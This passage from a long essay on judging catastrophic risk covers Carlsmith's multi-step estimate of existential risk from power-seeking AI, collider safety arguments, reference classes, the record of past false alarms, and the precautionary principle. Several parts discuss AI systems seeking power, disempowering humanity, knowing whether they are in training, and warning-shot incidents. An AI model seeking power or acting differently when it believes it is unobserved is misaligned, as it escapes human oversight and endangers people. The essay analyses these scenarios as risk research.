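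The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of his first three steps and lower ones to the last three. Multiplying their first three gives 42%, twice his 21%. They then gave 25% to the $1 trillion of damage, compared with his 65%, and 5% to a permanent loss of human power, compared with his 40%. They gave 40% to that loss being an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%, though he regards that last step as largely a question of ethics. Their numbers and written arguments changed his view only slightly.

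### Lists that leave something out

People can make the opposite mistake by adding probabilities carelessly. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many ways for an event to happen, and slightly overestimates each one, can make any event look likely. Ten mutually exclusive routes add up to 20% if each is given a 2% chance, but 50% if each is given 5%. People rarely do this sum openly, and instead say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to add them up.

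A list also misleads when people treat it as complete. A sceptic may think of three ways a technology could cause a disaster, show that none would work, and conclude that the technology is safe, though it could still cause a disaster in a fourth way. A worried person may make the same mistake by showing that three safeguards could each fail and concluding that disaster is coming, when a fourth might prevent it.

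*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives two examples from physics in which very able people left something out. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had neglected the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7, which contributed most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the other example, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat through the Earth that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin left out radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. Nobody had discovered it yet, so he could hardly have found his mistake by checking harder, as the bomb designers in principle could have.

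The result of Carlsmith's argument depends heavily on which outcome he breaks into steps. He lists what must happen for a catastrophe, so anything he has left out counts as safety by default. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that this may bias everyone towards low estimates, and suggests asking instead what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state takes six steps, each with an 80% chance. The chance of safety is then 26%, and the chance that something goes wrong is 74%. If catastrophe were the outcome that required six such steps, its chance would be only 26%.

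Carlsmith rewrote his argument in positive terms, but he kept the same steps and subtracted each probability from 100%, so 65% became 35%. This could reveal a bias caused by wording, but not a route that the steps leave out. He also tried a version with only three steps, which again gave about 5%, though he admits that he had got used to thinking in terms of six. A more demanding test would be to write one list for catastrophe and another for safety, estimate them separately, and check whether the two totals add up to about 100%.

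### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the uncertainty has been about the steps that an argument mentions. Ord and colleagues ask what to do about the chance that the argument as a whole is unsound, and they apply this to arguments for safety. Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader wants is:

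P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The sum is then:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The answer is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the reader's total would hardly change. The correction matters much less for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Doubt about an argument should also lower the estimate when the argument puts the chance of disaster at 99.9999%.

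A one in a thousand chance that an argument has a serious flaw seems reasonable, or even low. Researchers who studied a large database of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues recommend looking separately for mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations; checking only the calculations would not have revealed Kelvin's mistake.

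The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the paper admits that people have very little idea what it should be. Finding a hole in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, because plenty of bad arguments have true conclusions. Someone could also use the formula to raise an alarm about anything, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The paper's answer is that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer, but it means that the formula can't justify alarm until someone offers a causal argument for taking the danger seriously.

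### The collider case

Concerns about the safety of particle colliders prompted the paper. Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and by the late 1990s they concentrated enough energy that some people wondered whether they could destroy the Earth. One fear was of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. People also feared that a collision might make a black hole, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state, destroying everything in a bubble that expands at the speed of light.

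The usual reply was that cosmic rays hit the Moon and stars all the time, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon and stars are still there. A 1999 analysis used a version of this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Cosmic rays strike targets at rest, so anything dangerous they made would fly off at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave it nearly still. The analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, and how often any resulting strange matter would end up in a star and destroy it. Based on the number of exploding stars, it put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

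The argument needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers would find themselves on surviving planets even if such disasters were common. They got round this by using the age of the Earth. If disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year. Repairing the flaw therefore lowered the risk estimate, but by then the collider had been running for five years on an argument whose flaw the experts had missed.

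The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was more powerful, and the worry moved to black holes. Most physicists assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But some of them had also suggested using colliders to test Hawking's prediction, and critics asked whether it was wise to rely on a theory that the machine might refute. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments:

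- Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay rapidly.
- If they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then already have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth is fine.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

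The collider could destroy the Earth only if all three arguments failed, whereas a single bad step is enough to ruin the conclusion of a chain of reasoning. If the three arguments were independent and each had a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. They aren't fully independent, since the same two people put them together and the physics overlaps, but evidence from old stars is very different from Hawking's theory.

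Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published one for black holes at the collider, though Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. As a person's overall degree of belief, that figure is absurd, because any human argument is more likely than that to contain a mistake. It makes sense only as the probability of disaster if the argument is sound.

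Ord and colleagues praised the safety work but thought it should not settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and that the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive reason. The argument's layers provide part of such a reason, because a flaw in one would leave the others intact. CERN went ahead, and the machine produced its first collisions in 2009. No disaster has followed, though Tegmark and Bostrom's point limits how reassuring that is.

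### What makes a long argument more trustworthy

The collider case suggests that a reader should consider how an argument's parts support each other as well as how many there are. Thirty steps that each rest on separate, well-tested measurements may deserve more trust than four that all rest on one person's intuition. Carlsmith's steps vary a lot in what supports them. He could draw on expert opinion and several investigations by colleagues for the step about whether people can build the systems. He had to rely much more on judgement for the step about a permanent loss of human power, which is also where the superforecasters' estimates differed proportionally the most from his. Dividing a step further can show what it depends on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which uses claims close to Carlsmith's, separately lists the precondition that some systems will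 know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Researchers can look for evidence of that precondition on its own.

An argument is also more credible if it makes predictions that people can check before the outcome it warns about. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, in which weaker systems seek power in ways they shouldn't, before any failure that costs a trillion dollars. The attack on Hugging Face plausibly counts as one. If capable agents had been widely used for a decade and a serious search had found no such incidents, that would have been a reason to lower his estimate. But his argument also leaves open the possibility that people will respond to the warnings and fix the problem, so an early incident supports the middle steps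 of the argument much more than the final ones.

How far to trust an argument also depends on who has tried to refute it. Ord and colleagues recommend that a blue team try to assess a risk objectively and a red team try to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. They also want other people to repeat the calculations independently. An argument for danger would need a red team that tries to show that the danger isn't real. Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy wanted a thoughtful but distrustful reader to be able either to come round to its views or to say where it was going wrong, and the foundation paid for the superforecasters' reviews.

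These critics disagree about what is wrong. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the report clear and well-reasoned but considers 5% much too low. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would want so much power, and the superforecasters mostly doubt that the systems would get it. If the argument had a single obvious mistake, the critics would probably agree more on where it was, but an argument with several weak steps could easily draw criticism this varied.

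## The case for judging by past technologies and past warnings

A reader who can't find the mistake in a long argument can still ask how often similar arguments have turned out to be right. People who judge by the historical record first choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and find its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases. They consider the details of the new case only after that. Forecasters call judging by the base rate the outside view and judging by the details the inside view.

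The main reason for this order is that details can persuade people even when they don't matter. Suppose someone asks whether a ceasefire will last a year. Reading about the commanders and their supply lines would soon give her a vivid story for either answer. But if 12 of the last 40 similar ceasefires lasted a year, she can start at 30% and adjust only as far as the details justify.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the most to test this habit. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, which summarises advice from his book with Dan Gardner, recommends asking "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" The advice applies even to events that seem unique, such as the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony, because uniqueness is a matter of degree.

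Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of questions about world events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The training covered several techniques, so reference classes account for only part of the gain. Trained forecasters also recorded which techniques they had used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasts using reference classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next best technique. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The result is encouraging, but forecasters chose when to use each technique, and they may have used reference classes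 mostly on easier questions.

The tournament questions also concerned events only months or a year away. Tetlock, quoted by AI Impacts, concedes that nobody has been shown to forecast politics or the economy a decade ahead, except for what is "excruciatingly obvious". He also tells forecasters not to waste time on "cloud-like" questions, where sophisticated models do no better than random guessing. Whether a new technology will end humanity this century may well be such a question. If it is, the tournaments give us a reason to distrust everyone's forecasts about it, including confident reassurances.

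### Robin Hanson's argument from growth

The economist Robin Hanson applies the outside view to AI by extrapolating from the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he writes that "if past trends continue", the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade some time in the next few centuries. After that, the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now.

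Hanson therefore expects enormous change. But in the earlier transitions, large parts of the world sped up together, and he thinks a decade would give people plenty of time to notice that their AI systems were going wrong. He accepts that one system could suddenly outgrow all the others and exterminate humanity, but in 2023 he was disappointed that so many people found this likely, "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience".

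Three transitions are few to extrapolate from, and it isn't obvious when such a trend applies. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks whether anyone could use the history of economic growth to predict if a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction. They couldn't, and we know this because we understand roughly what bombs do. So we need some causal reasoning before we choose a trend. Hanson offers some when he argues that growth is steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said that examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, so someone who disagrees with him can look for such examples.

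### Two reference classes for AI

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that people should go ahead with AI anyway. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that he wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was. One version he considered starts from a low base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. Alexander answered with a different reference class, writing that a sapient species has created a more intelligent successor about a dozen times and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time.

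Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing the outcome, and that before the first trial every value of that chance is equally likely. After n trials in which the outcome occurred s times, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the inventions, this is (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 1%. For the successor species, it is (12 + 1) / (12 + 2), or about 93%.

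Neither number deserves much trust. The first depends on what counts as a major invention. A list of ten would give 8%, and a list of a thousand would give 0.1%. The rule also implies roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred major inventions will end humanity, which few sceptics would accept. The figure is this high because the rule starts by giving the first invention a 50% chance of causing extinction. A sceptic can reasonably start much lower, but then much of her confidence comes from that starting assumption and not from the hundred cases.

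The second number depends on a claim about human evolution that is mostly too strong. *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left, but fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years, and *Homo erectus* survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, long after species with larger brains had appeared elsewhere. Some older species may have gradually evolved into later ones rather than been wiped out. Mammal species typically last only about a million years, so most of these would have disappeared by now even without a rival. Anthropologists also disagree about which species descended from which, so it is hard to list a dozen pairs at all.

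The Neanderthals are the best case for displacement because they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. But researchers still argue about the roles of climate and small populations, and the two groups interbred. Neanderthals were our cousins rather than our ancestors, and no species in the list designed its successor or could test it first.

Alexander used the 93% figure to show that a sceptic who picks a reassuring reference class has to explain why it is better than an alarming one. It wasn't his own estimate. People on the forum LessWrong call trading rival classes "reference class tennis" and advise against doing it at all.

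Refusing to argue from reference classes seems too strict, since someone could weight each class by how good a guide she thinks it is. If she gave the inventions 90% and the successor species 10%, her estimate would be about 10%. But this is ten times the figure from the inventions alone, and nearly all of it comes from the class she thought less relevant. People would then disagree about the weights, and they can't get those from history.

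In his dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes two conditions for claiming to take the outside view. There must be only one defensible choice of reference class, and the new case must be as similar to the cases in the class as they are to each other. His example is estimating when you will finish your holiday shopping. This year's shopping may differ from every previous year's, but no more than those years differ from one another.

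AI fails the first condition if both of Alexander's classes are defensible. Whether it fails the second is less clear. A plough and a nuclear reactor have very little in common, so a sceptic can say that AI fits the class of inventions as well as they do. Others can reply that AI differs from all other inventions in an important way because it might pursue its own aims, which is again a causal argument.

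Yudkowsky's conditions, applied strictly, would also rule out much of what good forecasters do, since the hunt for Kony never had only one defensible reference class. A more moderate rule is to try several classes and compare the resulting estimates. The outside view is useful if the estimates all fall between 20% and 35%, but it provides almost no guidance if one is 1% and another is 93%.

### What survivors can't observe

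Another problem with the record of inventions is that nobody could have recorded an extinction. If many civilisations each made a hundred major inventions, and every invention had a 5% chance of killing everyone, only about 0.6% of the civilisations would survive. Historians in each surviving civilisation would find a perfect safety record, exactly as they would if the inventions had been harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the argument about colliders. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived, but they can't treat the record as an ordinary sample.

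People can observe disasters that fall short of extinction, though. If inventions often came close to ending humanity, we would expect a few to have killed a tenth or half of it. None has done so in a single disaster. This is probably better evidence for the sceptic than humanity's survival alone. It is much weaker evidence about dangers that would kill either almost nobody or everybody, and about recent inventions such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years.

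The same problem affects the record of warnings. Every past prediction that humanity was about to end has been wrong, but no one would be alive to observe a correct one. Warnings about lesser harms are more informative because people survive to find out whether they were right.

### How often past warnings were false

Critics of regulation often say that governments act on too many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to find environmental and health cases that someone had called a false alarm. They collected 88 and checked each against scientific reviews.

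They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, that the risk had not existed. The 88 cases came out as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
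| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin |

The other two false alarms were about irradiated food and a disease of maize.

The share of alarms counted as false depends heavily on the definition. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and most people would call that scare a false alarm. It doesn't count as one here because no government restricted the vaccine, even though many British parents stopped giving it to their children. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged clearly real or clearly false, 4 were false, or about 13%. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to 15 in 43, or 35%, but that goes too far, since the 11 include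 the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Critics have also attacked the verdicts. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) is a reply to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), the journal article behind the chapter. Cox called the idea of the study excellent but thought it had labelled many very uncertain risks as real. He argued that it had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes, and that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the whole list so that others could sort it themselves.

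A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the size of the harm. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although a 1996 government assessment did not find that most forests had suffered. Many of their cases came from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, by the American Council on Science and Health, a group sceptical of such scares. The review includes cases in which someone exaggerated a very small risk. The two sides can therefore agree about the facts of a case and still count it differently. This difference would matter a great deal if someone warned of extinction and the technology went on to kill a thousand people, because the risk would have been real but the warning greatly exaggerated.

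Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their evidence doesn't show this. They examined only alarms that critics had called false, which can show that the critics' lists were unreliable but not how often regulators are wrong. The agency's first volume, from 2001, has the opposite bias because every case in it was a missed danger. The editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms but, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, couldn't find any strong enough to include.

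A fairer method is to use a list that someone drew up before the answers were known. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected by 1977. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13, or about 42%, did not. Lawless picked disputes that had caught the public's attention, and less publicized warnings may have proved valid more or less often. Still, this is probably the most useful of these figures, and it doesn't strongly support either side.

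Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was sound. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. There were exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who had no research post and wrote about the dangers of DDT as a journalist and citizen. The amount of hype around a warning made no difference to how likely it was to be true.

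These cases mainly count against the lazy arguments that experts' warnings are nearly always wrong or nearly always right. They don't give a base rate for extinction, because the warnings were about things like food additives and pesticides.

### Wrong, heeded or ignored

The warnings about leaded petrol are easy to check because companies sold it anyway. In the 1920s, after several workers making the additive had died, American public-health experts warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. Drivers went on using it for decades, and researchers eventually confirmed the warning by measuring the lead in children's blood and the damage to their intelligence. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

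The best-known warning about overpopulation was wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did happen, but not on that scale, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then, in large part because of better crops. Ehrlich had said it was too late for any programme to grow more food to work, so the increase in food production counts against his prediction even if his warning encouraged it. Fear of overpopulation also helped to justify a campaign in India in the mid-1970s that sterilised millions of people, many under coercion.

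It is harder to judge whether a warning was correct when people heeded it. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked or there may have been nothing to fear. Telling which requires some evidence of what would have happened without the precautions.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and aircraft measurements soon showed that chlorine from these gases was destroying the ozone there. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The warning was right, and people heeded it in time to avoid much worse damage, but critics still included it in lists of false alarms in the 1990s.

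The evidence on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came from relaxing the precautions. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, they agreed to resume under strict containment. The US government issued rules in 1976 and began to loosen them within a few years. Laboratories have since done a vast number of such experiments, mostly under much lighter rules, without causing a known epidemic. Most of this work was therefore probably much less dangerous than biologists first feared. The pause may still have been sensible, because it was short and nobody knew this in 1974.

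The year-2000 bug allows a comparison between countries. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often depended less on old software, and they could use products that others had already fixed. The engineers were right about the fault. In Sheffield, an unrepaired system miscalculated women's ages and gave about 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. But nobody knows how much damage the fault would have done worldwide without the repairs.

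Self-replicating nanomachines don't fit any of these verdicts. Drexler warned about what could happen if someone built them, and nobody has. In 2004 he co-wrote a paper arguing that nanotechnology could manufacture things without self-replicating machines, so perhaps nobody ever will build them. A sceptic can fairly count the warning as attention spent on a remote possibility, but the fact that nobody has built such machines is little evidence about whether they would be safe.

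People may respond badly even to a real danger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander quotes in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, argues that anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner put much more of the blame on costs. They point out that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. How much harm the warnings did therefore depends on how many reactors would have been built without them.

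Alexander doesn't think the past harm done by exaggerated fears of progress settles what to do about AI. If Osama bin Laden opened a supervirus laboratory, he writes, that history wouldn't mean people had to leave it alone.

Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner think that, given what officials knew, it isn't obvious even now that they were wrong to act. But one adviser had suggested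 making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, and the minutes record no real discussion of that option.

### When failed warnings should count

Hanson has worried that people who raise the alarm about AI too early will look like mistaken fear-mongers. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander explains why an early warning may not be a mistake. In his example, a doctor warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then against 250 mg, then against 500 mg. The patient ignores him each time and is fine, but dies after taking 1,000 mg. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, only that it might, since every drug is toxic at some dose.

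How much a failed warning should count against someone depends on the probability he gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warner is right and that there is no danger at all. If he says that each of three steps has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and all three pass safely, her confidence in him should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If he says 90% for each step, it should fall to about 0.1%.

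The argument also needs a reason to think that the danger is rising. Alexander contrasts the doctor with a pundit who announces before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. Elections don't become more dangerous merely because there have been more of them, so each failed prediction should count against the pundit. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, because more advanced systems can do more harm if they go wrong. Someone who expects control to improve as fast as capability would disagree and treat each safe generation of models as somewhat stronger evidence that the next will be safe. Either way, if someone warns only that disaster "could" come, nobody can tell whether he is more like the doctor or the pundit.

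## The case for letting the stakes set the standard of proof

Alexander's doctor had good reason to warn his patient about each dose, although he thought each one would probably do no harm. Skipping an untested drug does little harm if the patient can manage without it, and taking it might kill him. People who let the stakes set the standard of proof generalise from cases like this to the view that the evidence a claim needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong about it. On this view, the same evidence that a rope is sound can be enough for someone hanging out washing and far too little for a climber.

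### The threshold for acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who does without it has an expected loss of p × L, so the precaution is the better choice on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.2% should pay for the precaution, even though she is 99.8% sure it will prove unnecessary.

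If a thousand warnings each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, about 999 would be false alarms. Heeding them all, at $1 billion each, would cost $1 trillion and prevent one $1 trillion loss on average, so the policy would break even. A long list of false alarms therefore isn't enough to show that people have been too cautious.

Few precautions work perfectly, though. If this one removes only a fraction e of the danger, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). It may also create a danger of its own, say a probability q of some other loss M. The condition is then:

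p > (C + q × M) / (e × L)

If the precaution removes only a tenth of the danger, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it also creates a 0.1% chance of a different trillion-dollar loss, the threshold rises to 2%. If that chance were 10%, the threshold would be above 100%, so the precaution would be a mistake even if the original danger were certain. Much of the dispute about any real precaution is about how much of the danger it removes (e) and how likely it is to cause another loss (q), which the simple ratio leaves out.

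### Whether scientists already weigh the stakes

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong. Rudner argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

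One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which takes another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey (1956) concluded instead that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then accepting and rejecting them isn't the scientist's job. Rudner's reply seems weak, because people can have a degree of belief without accepting a hypothesis about it. But a published probability usually depends on many earlier choices, and these are harder to make without considering the stakes.

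"Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also run this risk when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. The paper's examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals.

The method researchers choose affects how often they condemn harmless chemicals and how often they miss harmful ones. Suppose a rat normally has a 10% chance of developing a tumour, and a harmful chemical would raise this to 20%. Researchers expose 50 rats. If they call the chemical harmful when at least 9 rats develop tumours, they will condemn a harmless chemical about 6% of the time and miss a harmful one about 31% of the time. If they require at least 11 tumours, false alarms fall to about 1% but misses rise to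 about 58%. A minister who later reads that the study "found no significant effect" may never learn that someone had to choose the threshold.

This is part of Douglas's answer to the view that only the people who apply science should worry about the consequences. She adds that the public treats scientists' claims as authoritative, so mistaken claims can do damage. But she gives values only an indirect role. Scientists can use them to help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but never as evidence, so a manufacturer's losses are no reason to believe that dioxins are harmless.

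Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject even this. They point out that a significance test decides whether an effect in the data is real, and that scientists accept a theory only after many different kinds of test. They also expect disputes about evidence to fade as research continues, whereas disputes about social values may not, so bringing values into science would make agreement harder. This is a reasonable worry about science, but it doesn't affect how much evidence is needed to act, because they treat that as a separate question.

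### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known attempt to make policy reflect the stakes is the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version, which bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version. It calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

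The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the precautionary principle's most prominent critic, grants in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a low risk can justify regulation, and that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense. He objects to the strong form, which he thinks "leads in no direction at all", because nearly every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who bans a new drug because it may have hidden side effects leaves patients with the disease it might have treated. If any possible harm is enough to forbid a step, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor ban it.

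Sunstein then uses psychology to explain why so many people find the principle helpful if it forbids everything. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They pay more attention to hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than to less vivid ones, such as heat waves. When an outcome is frightening, they may neglect how improbable it is, and they often overlook a regulation's effects on the rest of the system. The principle seems to give clear advice because they are looking at only some of the risks, which in terms of the threshold means they have left out q × M.

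Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein criticized a version that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in historical cases the possible harms of regulating and of not regulating were usually far from equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong form as a burden-of-proof rule that makes companies research the risks of their products. Such a rule works only if it requires less than certainty, as Tegmark did when he asked for a bound on the risk.

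Sunstein also considers the weak form trivial, since everyone already accepts that regulators needn't wait for absolute proof. But people have often used the lack of proof as an argument against acting, as they did with asbestos and leaded petrol. A rule that excludes this common excuse isn't trivial, though it may be modest.

### Two repairs

Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel, both philosophers, have tried to find a version between these extremes. Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is much too cautious. Suppose one option will bring a benefit of 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another will bring 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first to avoid the 5, and would do so even if the 15 were 99% likely. Gardiner would therefore use it only when four conditions hold:

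- The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
- The threats are realistic.

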